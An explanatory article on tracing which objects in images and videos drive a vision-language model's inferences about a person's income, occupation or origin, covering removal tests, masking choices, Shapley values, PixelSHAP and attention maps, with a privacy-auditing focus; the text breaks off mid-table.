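# Tracing which objects drive a vision-language model's judgements about a person, and what such explanations can show

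## What does it mean to trace a model's judgement about a person to objects?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames along with text and responds in text. Given a clip of someone's home and a question about the owner, it can infer an age bracket, income band, occupation or marital status, based partly on the objects in the room. Object-level attribution means estimating how much each object influenced the answer and giving it a score. Researchers do this by hiding objects, reading the model's internal signals, asking the model, or editing one visible detail at a time. The scores matter most when the question concerns a sensitive attribute, meaning a fact such as income, health or religion that can expose a person to harm or unequal treatment.

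Suppose a model receives a forty-second video of a bedroom and a prompt asking for the owner's occupation and income, and for the objects that support each answer. It answers "student, low income" and lists its evidence as laptop 60%, phone 40%. This example is invented, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models for answers of this kind in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, a study of 508 everyday videos. They asked for a percentage weight on every object, and for "unknown" where the evidence was thin. A sample answer in one of their prompts puts a video's maker in the income band of 4,501 to 8,000 RMB a month and gives a smartphone 40% of the weight.

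### How the model reads the video

The model receives the clip as a set of still frames selected by software. By default, Google feeds its Gemini models one frame per second, all in a single pass. In some of their tests, Zhang and colleagues supplied 15 frames per video, whatever its length. The bedroom clip therefore becomes 40 frames by the first method and 15 by the second. A phone that somebody lifts into view for half a second may fall between two frames, in which case it cannot have influenced the answer.

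*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes the next steps for Qwen3-VL. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, turns small regions of each frame into lists of numbers called features. A second, much smaller network merges every two-by-two block of features into one visual token, a vector of the same size as those the language model uses for pieces of text. The system inserts a time stamp in ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. The visual tokens, time stamps and words of the prompt form one sequence, which the language model uses to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. The system picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so the picture enters the computation at several points.

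The tokens divide the frame into a grid, and no part of this procedure is set aside for an object such as the laptop. The laptop may spread over many tokens, in frame after frame, and some of those tokens also cover the desk. By the time the model produces the word "student", many layers have mixed numbers from across the sequence. The model outputs the word with a probability but no record of its causes. It generates the line about the laptop and the phone as text, in the same way as the answer. In the sample answer from Zhang and colleagues, the income band comes before the objects, so a model that follows that layout has already written the band when it starts the list. The list may still be right, but one has to check it against other evidence.

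The closest thing to a log comes from a newer mode of some Gemini models, which Google calls agentic. In this mode, the model chooses which parts of a video to load, and the response lists each load as a step. The list shows which parts the model loaded, but not what in those parts, if anything, affected the answer.

### In view, influential, or good evidence

Three questions about the laptop are easily confused: whether it is in view, whether it changed the model's answer, and whether it is good evidence that the owner is a student. An object detector, or anyone who can see the image, can answer the first. The second is about the model, and the direct way to answer it is to cover the laptop and ask again. The third is about people, not the model, and answering it requires knowing how much more often students have laptops in their bedrooms than other people do.

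An object's influence on a model's judgement may not match its value as evidence. The phone may have pushed the model towards "student" although nearly everybody owns one, which makes it weak evidence. A payslip on the shelf would be excellent evidence of income, but it may have had no effect on the model's judgement.

A real example comes from *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, a picture of a dormitory room and asked where its inhabitant came from. The model answered "Wisconsin" and cited the logo of the Green Bay Packers, a football team from that state. The logo is in the picture, and it is decent evidence, since a local team has many local fans. The answer very likely depended on the logo, because little else in a dormitory room points to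 one American state. But that inference assumes the model works like a sensible viewer, and nothing guarantees that it does.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual terms for this gap, plausibility and faithfulness, come from work on text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the plausibility of an explanation as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". "Laptop and phone" is a highly plausible explanation for the answer "student", but it is faithful only if those objects produced the answer. If the narrow bed and the shaky camera produced it instead, "narrow bed, shaky camera" would be the faithful explanation, though few people would find it convincing.

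Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

They also give two rules for testing faithfulness that are easy to break. First, the test must not rely on people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Second, the test should not rely on the correct answer. If the owner of the bedroom turns out to be a salaried accountant, the model was wrong, but particular objects still led it to that judgement. A test that rewards explanations for pointing at the right evidence measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

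An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of wrong answers, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

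Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always differ from the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Researchers have not since agreed on how to measure this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

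### Necessary and sufficient objects

"Produced the answer" is still vague, and two definitions sharpen it. An object is necessary if hiding it changes the answer. It is sufficient if showing it alone produces the answer. Both have graded versions, which Jacovi and Goldberg report from earlier work on text under the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For the laptop one can write them as two differences in probability:

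- loss from hiding it = P(student | whole video) − P(student | video without the laptop)
- loss from showing only it = P(student | whole video) − P(student | laptop alone)

A large first number means that the laptop was necessary. A small second number means that it was close to sufficient.

Suppose the model gives "student" a probability of 0.80 on the whole video, 0.75 with the laptop hidden and 0.78 with the laptop alone. The laptop is then nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, possibly because a phone in the video supports the same answer when the laptop is hidden. If hiding both lowers the probability to 0.30, the pair was necessary although neither object was. Someone who hid one object at a time would have found almost no effect from either, and might have concluded that neither mattered. Two objects can also matter only in combination. If the laptop suggests a student only when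 it is next to a pile of lecture notes, hiding either one changes the answer, and neither is sufficient by itself.

The model's own explanation, "laptop 60%, phone 40%", cannot represent such cases, so the percentages are at best a rough ranking. Shares that add up to 100 suggest that each object makes its own contribution, whatever else is in the room. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. They find that heat-map explanations rely on it, but they do not endorse it.

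### How well models infer personal attributes

Tracing a model's answers about a person is of practical interest because the answers are often right. In the first study on images, Tömekçe and colleagues collected pictures from Reddit, mostly with no person in them, and labelled by hand what each revealed about the person who posted it. The 554 labels covered eight attributes, and GPT-4V, the best of seven models, got 77.6% of them right. It got 76.4% right on pictures that showed no part of the person, so it was using the surroundings. It did much better on occupation (77.4%, though on only 31 labels) than on income (46.3%).

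Those models are long out of date, and newer ones are far more capable. The researchers kept a label only if they could infer it from the picture themselves and the poster's comments did not contradict it. The 77.6% score therefore applies to pictures from which a patient person could infer the label, and one should not expect it on an arbitrary snapshot.

Later work profiled people from collections of photographs instead of single pictures. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that accuracy suffered with only a few photographs and settles on ten per person. In the most recent study, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Radway, Robert and colleagues built an app called Priva-See, which 465 participants in the United States installed on their own phones. It sent up to ten photos, along with calendar entries, contacts and the current location, to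 openly available Llama models. Each participant rated five of the resulting inferences about themselves. Participants judged 48.8% of these accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate.

Radway and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, since a large company would have more data and computing power. That seems fair for capability, but nearly a quarter of the inferences were easy to confirm because they concerned the user "or someone close to them". Photos appeared in only 15.1% of the models' stated reasoning, compared with 36.3% for location, so the study covers phone data in general. It did not test video.

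Income was again the main problem, with wrong assumptions about it making up a third of all the inaccuracies that participants described. A typical error was to infer a person's income from the neighbourhood average. The sample may have made this worse, because 28.7% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population.

Participants also rated the models' stated reasoning, and these ratings correlated with their ratings of the inferences (rank correlation 0.59). Participants knew their own lives but could not see the models' computation, so they could only judge whether the reasons sounded right. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, the correlation is therefore not evidence that the stated reasoning reflects how the models reached their inferences.

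### Who wants an object-level account

Privacy auditors want to know what to blur. People interviewed by Zhang and colleagues asked for tools that would find the revealing parts of a video and hide them automatically. Such a tool must identify which objects, once hidden, make a correct guess less likely. If it relies on an unfaithful list, it will blur the wrong objects, such as a laptop, and leave the revealing ones visible.

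People who test for discrimination, by contrast, may object to an answer even when it is correct. In one Priva-See case, the model inferred an interest in African American culture from the name of a hair pick in a photo. Such an object can serve as a proxy, a visible feature that stands in statistically for an attribute that cannot be seen, in this case race. Suppose an advertiser's system lowered its estimate of someone's income because of the hair pick. To prove this, a tester would have to show that the object changed the estimate, not just that it was in the photo. Zhang and colleagues describe how a wrong stereotype of this sort could lead a system to keep withholding advertisements for well-paid jobs from a person.

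An explanation also matters to the person judged, who may in some circumstances have a legal right to one. Naming the evidence can help that person a great deal in correcting a mistake. From photos of someone standing beside a horse, Priva-See concluded that a participant had a personal connection to a horse, possibly as an owner or frequent rider. The participant explained that the photos showed their daughter. The horse almost certainly drove the answer and was fair evidence about the daughter, but the model had applied it to the participant. Someone who knew that the horse was the evidence could point out the error at once. If the list of objects is unfaithful, the person may dispute the wrong evidence. The owner of the bedroom would object that plenty of people with good salaries own a laptop, when the answer had come from the bed.

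## How is an object's influence measured by hiding it?

To find out whether the bed or the laptop produced the answer "student, low income", one can hide each in turn and ask the model the same question again. Researchers call this a removal test, an ablation or an occlusion. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works even on commercial systems that return only text. However, something has to replace the hidden object in the recording, and the replacement may itself affect the model's answer.

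### The procedure

A removal test starts with a list of the objects in the picture. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) had GPT-4o list the objects in each photograph twice and merge the two lists. SAM3, a segmentation model that outlines objects named in a short text, then drew a mask around each one. The researchers deleted duplicate masks and merged neighbouring masks with the same label, so that candles arranged in a heart counted as one object. They removed any mask that covered more than 30% of the picture and slightly widened the rest to include the objects' edges.

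These rules limit which objects the test can identify as influential. The researchers had told GPT-4o to leave out background such as sky and ground, and the size limit could easily exclude a bed that fills a third of the frame. If an excluded bed produced the answer, the test would not reveal it.

The process is shorter when the question names an object. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) takes the noun from a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" and passes it to Grounding DINO, a detector that finds things from a text description. An earlier version of SAM then turns the resulting box into an outline. A question about someone's income names no object, so it still requires the full inventory.

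In a video, the mask also has to follow the object. In *BeyondMasks*, Ekin, Sanli and colleagues (2026) had annotators click on the object in the first frame, used one program to outline it and another to carry the outline through the later frames, and corrected the result by hand at intervals. If a phone remains visible in even one of the forty frames that the model receives, the model may still use it, which can spoil the test.

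The tester must also choose between hiding one phone and hiding every phone. If a second phone lies on the shelf, hiding the first may not change the model's judgement, even if phones as a category affect it a great deal. Hiding one phone measures only what it adds to everything else in the room, so the tester has to hide them all to measure what the category adds.

The tester then asks the same question again, word for word, and more than once, because models usually pick their words partly at random and the answer can change even when nothing is hidden. If a model answers "student" in eight runs out of ten on the untouched video and "office worker" in the other two, two runs chosen at random will disagree about 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A tester who asked only once before and once after hiding the laptop could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the laptop.

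Wen and colleagues collected five descriptions of each original photograph and five of each edited one. They turned every description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity over all 25 original-edited pairs. An object's influence is one minus that average. Two batches of descriptions of the same unedited photograph would score a little above zero, so the score works better for ranking the objects in a scene than for deciding whether any one of them mattered.

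Across 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions, the 19 models matched people on the most important object in 57% to 65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. In one scene, hiding a fishing rod changed people's interpretation from fishing equipment to a pile of rubbish, but models often still inferred fishing from the rest of the scene or described the rod as if it were still there. A person guessing which object a model relied on will therefore often be wrong, so it is worth running the experiment.

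### What goes in the object's place

The simplest fill is a flat colour, such as black or grey. Other fills are blur, random noise and inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with a plausible background. *Hide and Seek* (2026) offers seven fills because different ones suit different images. It excludes images that the masking has ruined, for instance by covering everything.

How an object is hidden affects what the test measures. Covering a laptop with a grey box tests how the model answers when it cannot see what is there. Inpainting a bare desk in its place tests how the model answers when there is no laptop, and the absence of a laptop is itself information about the room's owner. The two results can differ, so a tester should say which one they report.

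Filling an object's exact outline with a flat colour leaves its shape visible, so a blacked-out laptop still looks like a laptop. Covering the whole rectangle around it hides the shape but also some of the desk. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, compared the two methods on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a picture, using only pictures that contained the object. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes for 96% of the original pictures, 90% with only the object's shape blacked out and 74% with the whole rectangle blacked out. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 93%, 75% and 44%.

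Silhouettes probably explain part of the gap between outline and rectangle, but the rectangle also removes useful surroundings, and we cannot separate the two effects using these numbers. Surroundings clearly affect which objects models report. When Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, six models still reported the original object in 27% to 63% of cases.

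### When the mask itself changes the answer

A picture with a black rectangle in it is unlike most pictures a model saw in training. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that this can badly distort the output of image classifiers, which choose one label for a picture. As they blacked out more small squares, ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, drifted towards labels such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which describe the masking pattern rather than the picture. It changed its answer quickly even when they covered the least relevant squares first.

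They then ran LIME, a common method that scores image regions by hiding and showing them, with eight fill colours for the hidden regions. For ResNet-50, the regions it picked out agreed across colours barely more than random choices would have. To fix this, they used a vision transformer, which reads an image as separate patches, and deleted the unwanted patches instead of painting over them. Its answers were much more stable.

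The fill can also change the answers of current vision-language models. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an allowed answer to the yes/no questions. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "unknown" 5% of the time when three quarters of the picture was blacked out, 81% of the time when the picture was mixed with heavy noise, and never when there was no picture. Gemma-3-12B gave similar results (9%, 78% and 0%), but four of the other five models almost never answered "unknown" under noise.

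The noise and the black patches destroy different amounts of information, so a difference between their results is expected. The zero is more informative, because a model that abstains when it lacks evidence should abstain most when it has no picture. These two models seem to have reacted to how the noise looked, so a tester who hides a laptop under noise and gets "unknown" as the owner's income should not conclude that the income estimate depended on the laptop.

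Masking an answer option can even make a model more likely to choose it. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) masked parts of multiple-choice questions about videos and found that hiding the text of the correct option slightly raised accuracy, probably because the masked option stood out from the others.

With an open model, an object can be hidden without painting over it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) leaves the picture unchanged and blocks the later text from drawing on the visual tokens that cover the object. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how completely such methods remove visual information. They removed the entire image from 100 POPE questions in six ways and compared the model's answer probabilities with those it gave when it received only text. They measured the difference with the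 Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which would be zero for a perfect removal. Blocking the tokens gave 0.37, while a black image gave 2.72, a blurred one 3.14 and a grey one 3.27.

The high figure for blur partly reflects the information that remains in a blurred picture. A flat grey picture contains no information, yet it produced the answers furthest from those the model gives without a picture. However, the researchers also scored how much each answer depends on the text, and all six methods ranked the questions in nearly the same order (correlations of at least 0.947 with token blocking). This suggests that comparisons can be reliable with a poor fill even when absolute sizes are not, though the methods ranked questions here rather than objects in a room.

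Blocking tokens has a drawback too, because information about the hidden object can remain in other tokens. Lan and colleagues point out that the vision encoder has already mixed information between neighbouring regions by the time the tokens exist, so the tokens that cover the desk may carry traces of the laptop. Covering pixels prevents this because the change comes before the encoder.

Inpainting gives the most natural pictures, but its mistakes also affect the model. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) reports that captions are more stable when the inpainting reconstructs the picture more faithfully. Its tests cover captions, not questions about people. To guard against inpainting mistakes, Wen and colleagues had fourteen annotators check that the objects were gone. They also repeated all 1,306 removals with an older, cruder inpainting model, and their main findings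 held. They measured changes outside the mask as well, because the editor sometimes changed those areas too. When it removed a television, for example, it also removed the pink glow on the wall behind.

### A control region

Whatever the fill, a tester needs to know how much of the effect comes from covering something, no matter what. The usual control is to hide a random region of equal size. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), which studies medical images, subtracts one effect from the other:

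- specific effect = drop from hiding the object − drop from hiding a random region of the same area

Suppose hiding the laptop lowers the probability of "student" from 0.80 to 0.60, and hiding an equal patch of wallpaper lowers it to 0.72. The laptop's specific effect is the difference between the two drops, 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. In a video, the patch should also appear in as many frames as the laptop and move in the same way. For some questions, *When Evidence Vanishes* uses a stricter control, hiding another highlighted region that is not the answer, so that both masks cover something conspicuous. It also repeats some tests with blank, grey, noisy, blurred, shuffled and swapped images, to check that a result does not depend on one way of altering the image.

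If hiding an object leaves the answer unchanged, the result is also ambiguous. *CaST-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about causes in videos, masks the evidence for each answer and asks the question again with "Unable to determine" as an option. A model that still answers correctly may have used evidence that the annotators missed or something else in view, or the wording of the question may have given the answer away. *CaST-Bench* discards such questions. In an audit of a judgement about a person, these are the cases to pursue, because an unchanged answer means that the model had another way to reach it.

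One can test directly whether a model infers a hidden object from its surroundings. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) inpaints one object out of each photograph and checks whether the model still detects it. If it does, the surroundings are enough to suggest the object, so hiding it gives little evidence about whether the model relied on the concept of that object.

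### Taking an object out of a video

Painting in a plausible background is harder in a video than in a photograph, because objects affect their surroundings. A laptop screen lights the pillow behind it, and a mirror may show the laptop from the other side. If the edit removes the laptop but leaves the glow and the reflection, the model can still infer that the laptop is there.

Ekin and colleagues measured how often this happens with 180 pairs of videos, each showing the same scene with and without an object. They filmed half the pairs on a tripod and generated the rest. Their masks cover only the object, so an editing method has to find the shadows and reflections itself. A Gemini model compared each edited clip with the object-free video and gave separate scores for removing the object and for removing its effects. These scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 and 0.73, close to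 the agreement among people (0.69 and 0.79).

*EffectErase* (2026), which was trained on 60,000 video pairs for this task, scored highest of ten methods, with 4.02 for removing objects and 3.16 for removing their effects. Steam and physical traces such as footprints were the hardest to remove, and six leading methods averaged about 2.0 and 2.1 on them. Similarity to the clean video didn't reliably indicate how well a method removed effects. DiffuEraser had the most accurate pixels but scored 2.63 on effects, lower than several other methods. The clips also averaged only five and a half seconds, and a forty-second bedroom tour leaves much more room for editing errors.

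VOID, a system from Netflix and INSAIT, removes an object and also changes what the object caused. In *VOID*, Motamed, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained the system on simulated pairs in which removing something changes the course of events. If VOID removes the middle of a row of falling dominoes, the last one stays upright. If it removes a person holding a balloon, the balloon floats away. In 125 comparisons with six other systems, 25 people preferred VOID's edits 64.8% of the time and the runner-up's 18.4% of the time.

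This is clearly better for film editing, but less obviously so for attribution. Suppose someone in the video holds a phone to their ear. An ordinary edit leaves an empty hand at the ear, which looks odd. An edit that also lowers the arm looks natural but changes the person's posture, which may itself change the model's answer. VOID also uses a vision-language model to identify which parts of the scene the removal should affect, so the test depends on that model's predictions about the scene. A narrow edit with a matched control seems better for measuring what the sight of the phone contributed, but a tester who wants to know how the model would have judged the same person without a phone needs the broader edit.

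### Answer change and accuracy change

Having asked again, one has to count the differences, and the most common way of counting can hide an effect completely. Suppose a tester hides the phones in 100 videos and compares the model's guesses at the owners' occupations before and after:

| With phones | Phones hidden | Videos | Effect on number of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 10 | −10 |
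| Wrong | Right | 10 | +10 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 10 | 0 |
| Right or wrong | Same answer | 70 | 0 |

Accuracy change, the shift in the share of correct answers, is zero here, but answer change, the share of answers that differ, is 30%. If repeated runs and a control region have ruled out chance and the effect of the mask, 30 of the 100 answers depended on the phones. Finding them requires comparing each video's answers with and without the phones hidden, because the total number of correct answers is the same in both cases.

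A privacy auditor can use accuracy change to measure whether hiding phones makes correct guesses rarer. In this example, hiding them gives no net protection, because ten owners escape a correct guess and ten others become exposed to one. Someone who asks what the model relied on needs answer change, because an object that misleads the model influences it just as much as one that helps. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* shows that misleading inputs are common in video questions. Masking the parts of the video that had counted against the correct answer raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points.

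Checking only whether the answer changes can miss an effect. If hiding the laptop lowers the probability of "student" from 0.80 to 0.55, the most likely answer is still "student". Lan and colleagues therefore recorded a margin, the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". Hiding the object shrank the margin even where the answer stayed the same. Where a commercial model does not reveal probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

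Abstentions should be counted separately from other changes of answer. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) hid regions of images and tracked how models answered. GPT-4o changed its answer often but tended to refuse when it lacked support for one, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 90B sometimes invented something. Those models are old, but the distinction still matters for a sensitive attribute such as income. A model that changes its answer from "low income" to "unknown" has stopped guessing, while one that changes it to "high income" is still guessing about the person.

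### Two objects and the Shapley value

Hiding one object at a time fails when two objects support the same answer, as the laptop and phone did in the earlier example. One remedy is to hide objects in every combination and average the results. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this in a principled way. Imagine starting from an empty scene and adding the objects one by one. Each object's contribution is the change in the answer at the moment it appears, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

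φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of objects, and the sum runs over every set S of objects that does not include object i. v(S) is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of a certain answer, when only the objects in S are visible. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the objects in which exactly the objects in S come before i.

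Suppose a room contains a book and a laptop, and v is the probability that the model answers "has a degree". In one case, either object is enough to produce that answer, while in the other, both are needed.

| Visible | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Book only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Laptop only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Loss from hiding the book** | 0 | 0.6 |
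| **Shapley value of the book** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With two objects there are only two orders, so each counts for half. Where either object is enough, the book adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second:

- φ(book) = ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0.3

Where the model needs both, the book adds nothing if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second:

- φ(book) = ½ × (0.2 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3

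The laptop gets the same values by symmetry. Shapley values thus correct the error of the simple test, which would have found no influence in the first case, but they also make two opposite cases look identical. Changing the model's answer by blurring the video would require blurring both objects in the first case and only one in the second, and a reader can't tell from the values 0.3 and 0.3 which case applies.

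The remedy is to report the probabilities behind the average. The quantity v(both) − v(book) − v(laptop) + v(neither) also separates the cases. It is −0.6 where the objects duplicate each other and +0.6 where they have an effect only together. Methods that compute such interactions exist, but Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues note that masking pairs makes them computationally demanding.

The objects' values always add up to v(everything) − v(nothing), which is 0.6 here, so they are easy to present as percentages. But these percentages, like models' self-reported shares, do not show how objects overlap or combine.

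The meaning of a Shapley value also depends on the choice of v. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use v to measure how far the visible inputs move the model towards the answer it would give from text alone. In an alternative version, v measures how far the inputs move the model away from the correct answer. Both versions use the same formula, but only the second is about accuracy.

The number of combinations doubles with each added object, so ten objects have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Each combination needs its own edited picture and its own runs, so researchers test only a sample. KernelSHAP, the standard method, draws combinations at random, mostly very small and very large ones, and fits the values that best explain the results. In the very small combinations, masks cover almost the whole picture, so the problems with unnatural images are worst there. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues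 used KernelSHAP with 1,500 combinations per question. They then trained a small network to predict the values directly, which was 187 times faster but requires access to the model's internal states.

### PixelSHAP

Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, combined these steps into PixelSHAP, a tool that works on any model that takes images and returns text. PixelSHAP finds the objects with Grounding DINO and outlines them with SAM. It then queries the model with each object hidden on its own, and again with randomly sampled combinations of objects hidden. It embeds each response, compares its embedding with that of the original response, and uses the similarity as v. The Shapley formula turns these similarities into a score for each object.

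Goldshmidt tested three ways of hiding an object, all on still images. Precise masking covers only the object itself, so its silhouette stays visible. A bounding box hides the silhouette but often also covers parts of neighbouring objects. Goldshmidt's proposed third method covers the box except where other objects reach into it.

For the evaluation, GPT-4o looked at photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, and wrote a question about one object in each. The test was whether PixelSHAP gave that object the highest score, which Goldshmidt reports as Recall@1:

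| Model or rule | Precise outline | Box | Box that spares neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Always pick the most central object | 37.5% | | |
| Always pick the largest object | 22.7% | | |

PixelSHAP clearly outperforms both simple rules, but its results depend on how objects are hidden. For GPT-4o, leaving neighbouring objects visible scored seven points higher than using the plain box. The plain box changed the responses most but found the intended object least often, presumably because it also hid parts of other objects. A large effect therefore doesn't prove that a tester has found the right object.

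The percentages measure how often the method points to the object the question was about, which need not be the object the model used, so they do not measure faithfulness. If GPT-4o answered a question about a cup by looking at the table around it, a faithful method would point to the table and score a miss. Goldshmidt reads the commercial models' higher scores as a sign that they attend more precisely to the relevant objects. This may be right, but the test cannot show whether a score is higher because the explanation is better or because the model behaves more as the question writer expected. A question such as "What does the owner earn?" has no intended object to compare the explanation with.

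Text similarity is also a crude measure of a changed attribute. "The owner probably has a low income" and "The owner probably has a high income" differ in one word and may have very similar embeddings. A longer answer that also says the income is low may be further from the first. Wen and colleagues showed that three different embedding models rank objects almost identically, so the choice of embedding is not the main problem, though they tested this on descriptions of whole scenes. For a sensitive attribute, it is better to extract the attribute's value from each response, or the probability of that value where available, and use it as v.

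Goldshmidt keeps the number of queries low by relying largely on hiding one object at a time. This approach reached a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values in TokenSHAP, an earlier method for text prompts. In the room where either the book or the laptop is enough, hiding only one of them would show no effect. The shortcut is therefore least reliable when one object can stand in for another, which is also when Shapley values are most needed.

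### Showing one object alone

All these tests remove something from a full scene. A test of sufficiency instead shows the object alone. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) used this kind of test in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* to study judgements about places instead of people. They took 2,392 objects from photographs of eight kinds of scene, including bedrooms, kitchens and coasts, and showed each object on a plain grey background. Two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-14B, had to choose the scene from the eight options. The prompt explained that the background was masked.

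| | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Scene, full picture | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Scene, object alone | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Scene, object alone, any plausible scene accepted | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Indoors or outdoors, object alone | 93.8% | 85.0% |

Guessing among the eight scenes would be right 12.5% of the time, so a single object is often enough to identify the scene. The models were nearly always right with the full picture, so a correct answer from the object alone usually matches their answer for the full picture. The relaxed score accepts any scene in which that kind of object appeared in the data. It shows that most errors were reasonable, but it is lenient, because an object found in four kinds of scene makes four of the eight answers acceptable.

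Objects found mainly in one kind of scene worked best, followed by common and large ones. Indoor scenes were much harder than outdoor ones, so the bedroom video may also be hard, since most of its objects could belong to many rooms and many owners. An object that is enough to identify a scene may not be enough to identify a fact about a person, because no object is as closely tied to an income band as a stove is to a kitchen. The study covers two models and eight scenes, and its percentages can't be assumed to hold for personal attributes.

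In another experiment, the language model behind InternVL received only the object's name instead of its picture. It scored 94% on the relaxed measure, compared with 85% for InternVL with the picture. Much of what a single object conveys about its surroundings can therefore be inferred from its name alone.

When they misidentified the object on the grey background, LLaVA still chose the correct scene 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0% of the time. An object can evidently drive an answer even when the model cannot name it correctly. In such cases, a list of evidence written by the model would misname the object or leave it out.

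## Do attention and other internal signals show which objects mattered?

Hiding objects requires editing the picture and rerunning the model for every object or combination. If the model is open, a tester can instead read its internal values during a single run and lay them over the picture as a heat map, which is much faster. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports 0.07 seconds for an attention map of a small Qwen3-VL model, compared with 1.8 seconds for hiding 64 squares of the picture in turn. But a bright spot on the laptop explains the answer "student" only if the answer depended on the laptop, and heat maps often don't match what the answer depended on.

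### Attention maps and object scores

The language model inside a VLM is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, has 1,024 heads. When the model is about to produce "student", each head compares a vector from the current position (the query) with a vector from every earlier token (the key), and turns the results into weights:

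- attention weights = softmax(query · keys / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then sums another vector from each token, called the value, in proportion to these weights. An attention weight is therefore one token's share of what a head reads.

To draw a map, a tester takes the attention weights on the visual tokens, averages them over heads and layers, and places each average at its token's position in the image grid. A variant called attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow information that passed through other tokens.

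An object's score is the sum of the map over its mask in every frame where the object is visible. Large objects collect more attention just by covering more tokens, so *Encoded but Unused* (2026) divides the attention inside and outside the object by the number of tokens in each region. If a laptop covers 10% of the visual tokens and gets 15% of the attention on the picture, it gets 1.5 times what an even spread would give it.

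### Gradients and activations

A gradient measures how much a word's score would change if a number inside the model rose very slightly. The model converts this score, called a logit, into a probability. Grad-CAM, a method from image classification, computes gradients for the vision encoder's features, which form a stack of grids, roughly one for each kind of pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero.

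Gradients can also correct an attention map. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a simple version:

- map = sum over layers and heads of attention × max(0, gradient)

Relevancy propagation combines these products across the network's layers. Each token starts out relevant only to itself. At every layer, it also takes on the relevance of the tokens it attends to, in proportion to the positive products. *GLIMPSE* (2025) adds weights so that important heads and layers count for more.

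A token activation map (TAM) measures how well each visual token's final-layer vector matches a word in the model's vocabulary. It then subtracts interference from earlier words and filters out isolated spots. The method uses neither attention nor gradients.

| Method | Meaning of a high score for the laptop |
|---|---|
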